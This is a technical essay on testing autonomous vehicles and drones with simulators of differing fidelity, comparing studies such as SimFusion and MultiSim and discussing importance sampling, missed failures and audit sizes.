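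The researchers ran 592 scenarios in both simulators, some chosen at random and some by a search for failures. The simulators agreed on 78.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 62.3% for FrenetiX. Nearly all of the agreements were passes. Only 1.7% of all scenarios, about ten, failed in both.

A footnote in the paper gives the precision and recall of the low-fidelity simulators as 6.5% and 11.3% for Autoware Mini, and 9.3% and 25.4% for FrenetiX. These figures can't be right as printed, because combined with the footnote's figures for passes, they imply about 62% agreement for Autoware Mini and 78.5% for FrenetiX, the reverse of the stated rates. They fit only if the footnote swaps the two systems. They also imply more spurious failures than missed ones, while the main text reports the opposite, so if the main text is right, precision and recall must be swapped too. On any of these readings,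 both lie between 6.5% and 25.4%, far below the 40% and 80% of the strait example.

With the systems swapped, the footnote also shows how much agreement to expect by chance. Two simulators that failed at the same rates, but independently of each other, would agree on about 77.5% of scenarios for Autoware Mini and 66.6% for FrenetiX. The actual simulators agreed barely more often than that for Autoware Mini and slightly less often for FrenetiX. Among scenarios that failed in low fidelity, high-fidelity failures were about 1.4 times as common as in the whole set for Autoware Mini, and less than half as common for FrenetiX. Ten shared failures are too few for precise ratios, but there is no sign in them that a low-fidelity failure was a useful guide to a high-fidelity one.

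The searches gave a similar result. The researchers ran each search six times and checked every low-fidelity failure by repeating it in high fidelity. The table shows the average number of confirmed failures per search. The surrogate column is for a search that replaced the high-fidelity simulator with a statistical model whenever the model's prediction was clear enough.

| Test | Search time | Low fidelity only | High fidelity only | Surrogate | SimFusion |
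|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian crossing | 3 hours | 16.7 | 76.2 | 164.0 | 246.8 |
| Car cutting in | 2.5 hours | 0 | 128.7 | 87.7 | 177.3 |
| Highway lane change | 6 hours | 6.2 | 16.2 | 36.5 | 43.8 |

In the cut-in test, the six low-fidelity searches found no confirmed failures in about 3,700 scenarios, although 40% of the runs in the high-fidelity searches failed. Developers using a plain screen would have found no problem with how the system handled cars cutting in.

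The low-fidelity simulators also ran only 1.8 to 4 times as fast as the detailed ones, compared with 100 times in the strait. Control variates would not have helped either. By the formula given earlier, they save time only if ρ² exceeds 0.64 at a speed ratio of 4, or 0.92 at a ratio of 1.8. Based on the footnote's figures, ρ² was about 0.02 or less.

### Predicting where the simulators agree

SimFusion nevertheless found 2.1 times as many failures as the high-fidelity search, averaged over the three tests, with 31% fewer high-fidelity runs. It does this by predicting agreement instead of failure:

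1. The tester runs a set of scenarios in both simulators and labels each one "agree" or "disagree".
2. A classifier learns to predict the label from the scenario's parameters, such as the speeds of the car and the pedestrian.
3. An evolutionary search combines and alters the most dangerous scenarios found so far to create new ones.
4. If the classifier puts the probability of agreement above 0.8, the new scenario runs in low fidelity. Otherwise it runs in high fidelity.
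5. The result guides the next round of the search, whichever simulator it came from.

The researchers argue that agreement between the two simulators is easier to learn than the behavior of a whole driving system, which a surrogate has to imitate. SimFusion also found more varied failures than the high-fidelity search did. When the researchers grouped similar failures together, SimFusion had found failures in 88% to 100% of the groups, depending on the test, and the high-fidelity search in 60% to 83%.

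The classifier's contribution is less clear. SimFusion found only 17% more failures for Autoware Mini and 22% more for FrenetiX than a version that chose the simulator at random. Random choice must therefore have found about 1.8 and 2.2 times as many failures, respectively, as the high-fidelity search. By these numbers, most of the gain came from mixing two simulators, although the researchers attribute it to the learned predictions. They suggest that mixing may help because each simulator leads the search through the scenarios differently.

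The classifier also needs training data, and for Autoware Mini the paired runs that supplied it took 7.4 hours. Spread over six searches, those hours raised the average time per confirmed failure from 44 to 62 seconds. If a tester made only one three-hour search for pedestrian failures, the time per confirmed failure would be about 152 seconds, slightly worse than the 142 seconds of the high-fidelity search. Agreement between the simulators also depends on the driving software, so a team that changes its software every few weeks may need new paired runs each time and might never save as much time as those runs take.

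Finally, the researchers reran in high fidelity a sample of scenarios that had run only in low fidelity and passed. In the pedestrian test 20% failed, and in the lane-change test 16% failed. The classifier had sent these scenarios to the low-fidelity simulator because it predicted that the two simulators would agree. In the high-fidelity searches, 21% and 23% of all runs failed, so even when the classifier predicted agreement, a low-fidelity pass was weak evidence that a scenario would pass in high fidelity.

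### Two detailed simulators can disagree as well

Poor overlap can have causes other than low fidelity. In *Digital Twins Are Not Monozygotic*, Borg, Ben Abdessalem and colleagues (2020) compared two commercial driving simulators, PreScan and Pro-SiVIC, neither of which is a simplified version of the other. They tested a system that warns the driver of pedestrians ahead. To keep the comparison fair, they used a bare scene with one straight road and one pedestrian, so five numbers defined each scenario.

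A search in each simulator produced 400 scenarios with a collision or a near miss. A scenario counted as unsafe if the system also failed to detect the pedestrian. Borg and colleagues then ran each set in the other simulator:

| Search made in | Unsafe scenarios found | Still unsafe in the other simulator |
|---|---|---|
| PreScan | 229 | 78 (34%) |
| Pro-SiVIC | 236 | 212 (90%) |

Suppose a tester had screened scenarios in Pro-SiVIC and used PreScan as the reference. Precision would have been high, at 0.9, but recall would have been poor, because only 34% of the failures that a search in PreScan found also occurred in Pro-SiVIC. The tester would learn this only by running the comparison in both directions. These figures come from failures found by search, so they might differ for scenarios drawn from an operating distribution.

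Of the 151 PreScan failures that disappeared in Pro-SiVIC, 106 disappeared because the car and the pedestrian no longer came dangerously close. In the other 45, the encounter was still dangerous, but the system detected the pedestrian. Even on a straight road, then, differences in how the car and the pedestrian moved mattered at least as much as differences in what the sensors picked up.

How much the simulators disagreed depended on the measure. When Borg and colleagues moved the Pro-SiVIC scenarios to PreScan, the smallest distance between the pedestrian and the warning zone changed by at most 1 meter in 87% of cases. The time to collision, which the simulated sensor calculates, changed by more than 3.5 seconds in 49%. They recommend guiding searches by measures that depend little on a simulator's sensor models. This should make results more consistent, but a search guided only by distances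 gets no signal when the sensors start to fail.

In both simulators, the system missed the pedestrian in every dangerous scenario where the car was traveling at 72 km/h or more. A developer could have learned from either simulator that speed was a problem, even though many individual failures in one didn't occur in the other.

The study also found a timing fault outside both simulators. Pro-SiVIC sent out data every 40 milliseconds, but the program running the warning system was too slow to read it all and lost every fifth message. This left gaps of 80 milliseconds, in which a car at 72 km/h travels 1.6 meters, more than the 1-meter limit for a near miss. Borg and colleagues found that the lost messages made no difference when they ran each Pro-SiVIC scenario 20 times and used the most frequent result, but a tester who didn't measure the loss could easily have blamed the warning system.

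### Failures that begin with perception

The clearest evidence about causes comes from a small robot car with a camera and a laser depth sensor. Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, drove it around indoor tracks in four kinds of test:

- pure simulation;
- a real car that received only simulated sensor data;
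- a real car with virtual objects added to its real sensor data (mixed reality);
- a real car with real obstacles.

They tested two driving systems. The modular system located obstacles with the depth sensor, then planned a path around them. The end-to-end system was a neural network that turned camera images directly into steering commands. The table shows the number of failures out of the total number of runs in each of the two hardest situations. In the first, one obstacle stood on a bend and another just after it. In the second, the car drove in a room where the neural network had not been trained.

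| System and situation | Simulation | Real car, simulated sensors | Mixed reality | Fully real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modular, obstacles at a bend | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, obstacles at a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

For the end-to-end system, all the failures in simulation at the bend were spurious, and simulation missed every failure in the unfamiliar room. With so few runs the exact rates are unreliable, but such a complete reversal between the two situations is hard to attribute to chance.

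To find the cause of the modular system's failures, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real car then completed all eight runs, as the simulated one did, and the typical difference between their paths fell from 1.37 to 0.25 meters. The failures had therefore come from perception. The simulated motion was also inaccurate. In separate tests, the simulated car's left turns had a radius 45% too small. The steering software could correct for that error as it drove, but not for errors in the perceived positions of obstacles.

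*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021), an earlier study with a similar car, found a better match. It compared a 1:16-scale car with a detailed simulation of the same car and track. Three neural networks had to keep the car in its lane while the researchers degraded the camera images with noise, blur, fog and other effects, each at five strengths. The researchers also tried adversarial attacks, which are small changes to an image designed to mislead the network. They made 642 one-lap runs, half in simulation.

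For the degraded images, each failure was scored by how far the car left the track and how early in the lap. The simulated and real scores matched in 58% of the 285 pairs. The real car did worse in 27%, and the simulated car did worse in 15%. Of 86 runs that succeeded in simulation, 25 failed on the real car. Judging by the reported totals, about nine out of ten runs that failed in simulation also failed on the real car. Failures overlap far more here than between the driving simulators in *SimFusion*.

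The design probably explains much of the difference. The researchers applied the same fog or blur to the simulated and real images, so the main cause of failure was present in both. Failures were also common, occurring in about 72% of real runs with degraded images, which makes a high overlap easier to reach. Testers can add a cause of failure to a simulator this way only if they already know about it. For example, if the developers of the vessel in the strait already knew that it lost fishing boats among radar echoes, they could add lost contacts to the low-fidelity simulator.

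Adversarial attacks did more damage in simulation than on the real car in 16 of 36 pairs, and never did less. Stocco and colleagues think that natural variation in real images weakens an attack designed for exact pixel values. More realistic sensor noise can thus remove failures as well as cause them. However, the researchers trained a separate copy of each network for the simulated and the real car, so some of the differences may come from the training.

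They also found a way to choose which simulated successes to check on the real car. They randomly switched off parts of a network and measured how much its steering command varied, a common sign of uncertainty. Checking only the most uncertain half of the successful runs would have revealed 21 of the 25 hidden failures. The method requires access to the network's internals, which a contractor may not allow.

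### Motion, timing and decisions

If perception causes most of the trouble, simulation should do better when perception plays no part. Saeed, Saleh and colleagues (2026) provide a test in *Planner–Controller Interaction for Ackermann Navigation*. Their 1:10-scale car received its exact position from outside in both simulation and reality, so it never had to work out where it was. They combined three steering controllers with two route planners and ran each combination five times in each environment, for 60 runs in all.

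They then ranked the six combinations and compared the rankings using a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones:

| Measure | Rank correlation between simulation and hardware |
|---|---|
| Changes in commanded speed | 0.94 |
| Average distance from the planned path | 0.89 |
| Changes in commanded turning rate | 0.77 |
| Time to finish | 0.60 |
| Final distance from the goal | 0.03 |
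| Distance driven, relative to the plan | −0.71 |

Simulation predicted well how closely each combination followed its path, but not its speed or stopping position. Saeed and colleagues link this mismatch to the throttle. The simulated car drove at exactly the commanded speed, while the real one went faster than commanded, by an amount that varied with the route planner. As a result, the choice of planner barely changed the smoothness of steering commands in simulation but changed it greatly on hardware. With only six combinations, even a correlation of 0.77 would arise by chance about one time in ten.

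All 60 runs reached the goal, so the benchmark can show whether rankings carry over but not whether failures do. Rankings still matter for guided search and for a developer choosing between two versions of the software. Saeed and colleagues also review earlier work in which rankings changed. Kadian and colleagues compared nine navigation programs and found a correlation of only 0.18 between success rates in simulation and on a real robot. The correlation rose to 0.844 after they tuned the simulator's settings. Kong and colleagues found that the ranking of three steering methods changed on a real car because the more complex methods took too long to compute, a delay the simulator had not reproduced.

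In the test closest to defense, *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions* (2026) looked for faults in how a search-and-rescue drone switches between modes, such as taking off, hovering, and handing control to a human pilot. The researchers simulated 11,160 flights with different commands, delays, wind and sensor disturbances. Of these, 77 failed, and the researchers sorted the failures into 11 types. Three types were mistakes in the rules for judging a run, one was a fault in the autopilot, and seven were faults in switching modes. The programmers had found only one of them during 18 months of ordinary development.

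The researchers repeated six of the seven failures with a real six-rotor drone, and four occurred again. The drone ignored a command to land while hovering, did not give the pilot control during takeoff, and ignored a command to return home. In the fourth case, it switched rapidly between landing and flying, and the pilot had to step in to prevent a crash. These faults lie in the rules that decide which command the drone follows. The simulation ran the same autonomy software and the same version of the autopilot as the real drone, so it is not surprising that these failures appeared in both.

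The two failures that did not recur in flight both involved a geofence, a virtual boundary that the drone must not cross. In simulation, the drone ignored the pilot after reaching the boundary, but in flight it obeyed. The researchers attribute the difference to the simulated geofence, and they noticed that the real one often reacted earlier than expected. Even a fault in decision logic can therefore be spurious if the simulator triggers the decision at the wrong time.

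They left out the seventh fault, which GPS noise had caused, because they couldn't control satellite reception outdoors. So the faults that depend on sensors are the least likely to carry over and also the hardest to check. As at Keyport, the flights tested precision but not recall.

### Which failures carry over

These results support a rough ordering of failures by how well they carry over between simulators. Faults in decision logic carry over best, if both simulators run the real decision software. Geometric failures, such as a path that leaves too little room, come next. The same pattern often recurs, but under somewhat different conditions, as at Keyport, where the decisions appeared only after the team had altered the scenarios. Failures that depend on speed, delay or exact timing carry over less reliably, and failures that begin with perception carry over least reliably.

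This ordering has exceptions at both ends. Koren and colleagues had their largest saving when the low-fidelity simulator replaced detailed perception with simple noise, and in Borg's study more failures disappeared because of motion than because of detection. The ordering also comes from a handful of systems, many of them toy-sized, and from failures much more common than one in a thousand. Rare failures may need several unusual conditions at once, which gives the simulators more chances to differ.

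For a defense tester, this makes a single recall figure misleading. If all the missed failures in the strait begin with a lost radar contact, recall will fall as the software improves. Suppose the developers fix three quarters of the 80 failures that screening confirmed and cause no new ones. That leaves 20 visible failures and 20 hidden ones per 100,000 scenarios. Recall has dropped from 0.8 to 0.5, and the maximum gain from importance sampling with the low-fidelity simulator has dropped from a factor of 5 to 2, even though neither simulator has changed. If the developers fix all 80, recall is zero, and the low-fidelity simulator will show no real failures even though the vessel still fails once in every 5,000 crossings.

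## Whether a misled search can be noticed in time

A low-fidelity simulator can report spurious failures or miss real ones, and the spurious ones are easier to notice. They show up when the tester reruns the flagged scenarios in high fidelity, so screening measures precision without extra runs. Missed failures go unnoticed unless someone also tests, in high fidelity, scenarios that the low-fidelity simulator did not flag.

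### What a random audit takes

The most direct check is to run a random sample of unflagged crossings in high fidelity. In the strait, about 0.02% of these crossings fail, so the chance of seeing no failure in n runs is (1 − 0.0002)ⁿ, which falls to 5% at about 3 / 0.0002, or 15,000 runs. The audit would take more than twelve times as long as the 1,200-hour screening it checks. Ten hardware benches running day and night would need two months, and by then the developers would probably have changed the software.

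| Random runs outside the flagged region | Chance of seeing a missed failure | Missed-failure rate that a clean result rules out, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | above 3% |
| 1,000 | 18% | above 0.3% |
| 5,000 | 63% | above 0.06% |
| 15,000 | 95% | above 0.02% |

The audit is itself a rare-event problem, and it gets harder as the low-fidelity simulator gets better. With 80 visible failures per 100,000 crossings, showing that recall is at least 0.95 takes about 71,000 runs without a failure. Plain random testing needs 99,900 runs to estimate the whole failure probability, so this audit would use up most of the runs that the low-fidelity simulator had saved.

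A small reserve of random runs is still worth keeping because it can expose a badly wrong simulator. In the SimFusion experiments, 16% to 20% of the sampled scenarios that passed in low fidelity failed in high fidelity. Rerunning fewer than 20 of those passes at random would have had a 95% chance of finding at least one such failure. Testers can also do random runs without a theory about what the simulator gets wrong, and those who mix the operating distribution into an importance sample already have some random runs.

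### Weights that look healthy

Importance sampling has warning signs of its own, which take no extra runs. The best known is the effective sample size, which a tester can calculate from the weights w of the n runs:

nₑ = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

If all the weights are equal, nₑ equals n. If one weight dominates, nₑ is close to 1.

*Monte Carlo* (Owen, 2018) applies the check to a software project with ten tasks of random length, estimating how often the project would take more than 70 days. Owen first made every task four times as long on average. The 10,000 runs then had an effective sample size of only 4.9, and a single run held 43% of the weight. Lengthening only the four tasks on the critical path, where any delay holds up the whole project, gave an effective sample size of 7,470 from 200,000 runs.

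Many testers instead stop when the variance estimated from their own runs is small enough. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015), in *The sample size required in importance sampling*, call this inherently unreliable. According to R-bloggers' *importance sampling with infinite variance*, they show that this stopping criterion will probably be met by a sample size that depends only on the chosen tolerance, however hard the problem is. They suggest monitoring the largest weight as a share of the total weight.

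None of these checks can detect a failure region that the tester has never sampled. If the tester in the strait draws only flagged crossings, every weight is 0.002. The effective sample size of 1,000 runs is then 1,000, the highest possible, even though the estimate is 20% too low.

The hundred testers who drew a tenth of their runs from the operating distribution have a similar problem. For 98 of them, the failing runs all have the same small weight. The other two each drew a failure that the search had missed, which holds about 93% of the weight and reduces the effective sample size of the failing runs to 1.2. This low value correctly warns of a problem with the search, but it appears only for testers who have already drawn a missed failure.

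Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) prove in *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* that a missed region can go unnoticed in this way even when the biasing distribution formally covers everything. In their example, failures occur at both extremes of a normally distributed quantity, and the biasing distribution is centered on one extreme.

In the earlier cross-current example, where currents average zero with a standard deviation of 1 knot, suppose the vessel fails at 3 knots or more in either direction. The true failure probability is then 0.27%. The tester again centers the biasing distribution on 3 knots eastward, but this time gives it a standard deviation of 1 knot instead of 0.3. A typical set of 1,000 runs would give:

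| Quantity | Typical result |
|---|---|
| Failing runs | about 500 |
| Estimated failure probability | 0.135%, half the true value |
| Reported relative standard error | 6% |
| Effective sample size of the failing runs | about 230 |
| Largest weight among the failing runs | less than 1% of their total |

Every figure except the estimate looks normal, and the tester has nothing to compare the estimate with. The chance that any one run draws a westward current of 3 knots or more is about one in a billion. Calculating the effective sample size over all 1,000 runs, including the harmless ones, doesn't help much. It would usually be a few dozen at most, but a biasing distribution that covered both directions would also score about 30, because any distribution that favors rare events differs greatly from ordinary conditions.

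*Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling* (Beh, Flayac and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact condition for such estimates to converge as failures become rarer. Roughly, the number of runs must be much larger than w/p for nearly all the failures that occur in operation. In the cross-current example, half of those failures are westward, and for them w/p is at least 270 million. For the hundred testers in the strait, w/p is 10,000 for a fifth of the failures, so 1,000 runs each were too few. But a tester can't check the condition from the sample, because it depends on how often each kind of failure occurs in operation, and the sample contains mostly the failures that the biasing distribution favors.

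Adaptive methods can make the same mistake without a misleading simulator. Owen tested the cross-entropy method, which repeatedly moves the biasing distribution toward the failures it has found, on a problem with two equally likely failure regions. After ten rounds of 1,000 runs, the method had settled on one region, and its estimate of the failure probability was about half the true value.

To avoid the problem, Arief and colleagues propose calculating an upper bound instead of a direct estimate. Their method counts a scenario as safe only if another at least as severe in every respect has passed, and treats all others as possible failures. The bound may be far too high, but it doesn't leave out a failure region. The method works only if making conditions harsher never turns a failure into a pass. Autonomy software can violate this condition, as the vessel does when it cuts in front of a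 slow ferry but waits for a fast one.

### Tests aimed at what the simulator leaves out

An audit needs far fewer runs if the tester can guess where the missed failures are. Suppose the radar loses a fishing boat in 1% of crossings, and all 20 missed failures per 100,000 crossings happen in those 1,000. A tester who knows that the low-fidelity simulator doesn't model radar clutter can limit the high-fidelity runs to crossings where the radar loses the boat. One in 50 of these fails, so about 150 runs give a 95% chance of seeing a failure. Random crossings would take about 15,000 runs. The tester can also use the result in the estimate, since a 2% failure rate in 1% of crossings adds 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure probability.

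To plan such tests, the tester needs a list of everything the low-fidelity simulator leaves out or simplifies, such as sensor errors, delays, currents and the autopilot. The tests will miss any cause that is not on the list or that the high-fidelity simulator leaves out. If the tester tries only one omission at a time, the tests will also miss interactions between two omissions.

Graded measures, such as passing distance, can reveal an omission that isn't on the list. A lost contact may make the vessel turn late and pass 300 meters closer than it does in the low-fidelity simulator, usually without breaking the limit. If that happens in 1% of crossings, 300 random crossings run in both simulators have a 95% chance of including at least one such case. The distances in the two simulators would then differ clearly, even if neither run broke the limit.

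This works only if the hidden cause also affects crossings that don't fail, and by more than the ordinary differences between the simulators. If a software decision changes only within a narrow range of ferry speeds, crossings outside that range give no warning. Measures that depend on the simulated sensors are better for an audit because they show where the simulators treat sensing differently, although Borg and colleagues recommended guiding a search by measures that depend little on those sensors. For the vessel, a tester could compare across simulators when the software first tracks each ship.

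### After a software update

Each new version of the autonomy software can change where the simulators disagree. Rerunning the 80 confirmed failures in high fidelity takes 80 hours and shows whether the fixes work. Repeating a fixed set of paired crossings, with graded measures, shows whether the gap between the simulators has grown. Both checks repeat earlier scenarios, so they can miss a failure that the update introduced elsewhere.

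A tester can easily see that precision has fallen but can't infer from this that recall has fallen too. If the developers fix three quarters of the visible failures and the 120 spurious ones remain, precision falls from 0.4 to 0.14. It would fall just as far if the simulator had missed no failures.

Results from random audits can accumulate over several versions. Suppose a program runs 1,000 unflagged crossings on each of 15 versions, and the radar failure is present in all of them. There is a 95% chance that the failure appears at least once in the 15,000 crossings, though possibly only after the vessel has entered service. If an equally frequent failure arrived with the latest version, the chance is only 18%.

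### Adding a second simulator

Some engineers propose checking one simulator against another. In *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing*, Sorokin, Biagiola and Stocco (2025) present MultiSim, a search method that runs every scenario in two simulators. They tested it on three neural networks that keep a car in its lane, using different pairs of the driving simulators BeamNG, Donkey and Udacity. Each scenario was a winding road, and the car failed if it strayed more than 2.2 meters from the center of its lane.

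The search favors roads where the car strays far in both simulators and by a similar distance. Sorokin and colleagues reran some of the failures five times each in the third simulator and counted a failure as valid only if it occurred every time. On average, 70% of MultiSim's failures were valid, compared with 47% for searches in a single simulator. An earlier method, which searches each simulator separately and compares the results afterwards, reached 65%, and MultiSim found up to 3.4 times as many valid failures.

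The best pair of simulators depended on the driving system. BeamNG with Donkey reached 99% for one network but only about 25% for another, for which BeamNG with Udacity reached 80%. A tester with a new system would not know in advance which pair to use. Single-simulator searches generally found more failures in total, and for one network a search in Udacity alone found about as many valid failures as the best pair did.

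These results measure precision, and they count a failure as valid if a third simulator confirms it, so they do not show how many would occur on a real road. More importantly for missed failures, MultiSim gives low priority to roads on which the simulators disagree. Sorokin and colleagues also trained a classifier to predict disagreements so that the search could skip those roads. In the strait, a search that accepted only failures found in both simulators would discard the 20 that appear only in high fidelity.

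An auditor would want to search instead for cases where the simulators disagree. Sorokin and colleagues built such a search to collect training data for their classifier, rewarding large differences between their two simulators. The same method could find some missed failures sooner than random runs would if it compared a low-fidelity simulator with a high-fidelity one. But every step requires a high-fidelity run, and if the search found nothing, the auditor still couldn't put an upper limit on the number of missed failures.

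### When both simulators make the same mistake

A second low-fidelity simulator helps only if it misses different failures from the first. Suppose it also has a recall of 0.8, and its misses are unrelated to those of the first. Of the 100 high-fidelity failures, 64 will appear in both simulators, 16 in only the first, 16 in only the second, and 4 in neither. After confirming the failures in high fidelity, a tester can estimate the total from the overlap as 80 × 80 / 64 = 100, the same way ecologists estimate a fish population from two catches.

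Now suppose that both simulators give the software the true position of every ship. They show the same 80 failures and miss the same 20. The formula gives 80 × 80 / 80 = 80, so the tester concludes that the simulators missed no failures. This can easily happen, because developers in different organizations leave out the same hard-to-model effects, such as radar clutter and communication delays.

Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SimVerity*, measured such a case in a smart home. They sent commands to real lamps and checked the result after a set delay, as short as 0.05 seconds. The SimuHome simulator had passed all 240 trials, but a camera showed that in 42 of them the lamp had not yet visibly responded by the time of the check. The lamp eventually reached the right state in every trial, so a tester who looked only at the final state would have found no failures.

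Zhan and colleagues then compared a second simulator, S5-HES, with the stored results of 160 trials. Its clock advances in steps of 0.1 seconds, so it could not evaluate the 40 trials with the shortest delay. On the other 120, the two simulators always gave the same result, and both gave a pass to 21 trials in which the camera showed a failure. Requiring a pass from both simulators reduced the share of passes that failed in reality from 18.75% to 17.5%, but only because S5-HES produced no result for a quarter of the trials.

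Complete agreement can therefore be a warning. Two imperfect simulators with unrelated errors should sometimes disagree. If they never do, probably either both are right or both are wrong in the same way, and only comparison with a better reference can show which. The lamp failures were far more common than one in a thousand, and they came from one home. Similar trials at two other sites produced no wrong final states or status reports, because the devices there reported a change only after confirming it. The study is good evidence that two simulators can share an omission, but not of how often this happens.

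A tester should therefore choose a second simulator for what it includes. A crude model of the vessel's motion combined with realistic radar clutter would be a better check on the strait simulator than another detailed hull model with perfect sensing. Even the high-fidelity simulator may omit some of the same things as the low-fidelity one. Only live tests can expose these shared omissions, which is one reason accreditation depends on live data.

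Physical tests can also show where to look next. Zhan and colleagues calculated from their measured trials how often a pass had failed in reality, depending on what they checked and the command's type and path. They used these rates to predict failures on a new path, in which a door sensor switched on a lamp. In all eleven test sessions, the predictions were more accurate than ones based only on the path and the delay. But in seven of the last eight, a simple table of each device's past delays was even more accurate.

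A vessel program could keep a similar record of scenarios that passed in low fidelity but later failed in high fidelity or at sea, sorted by weather, traffic and sensor conditions, and use it to choose its next audit runs. But the program has to find some missed failures before it can start the record.
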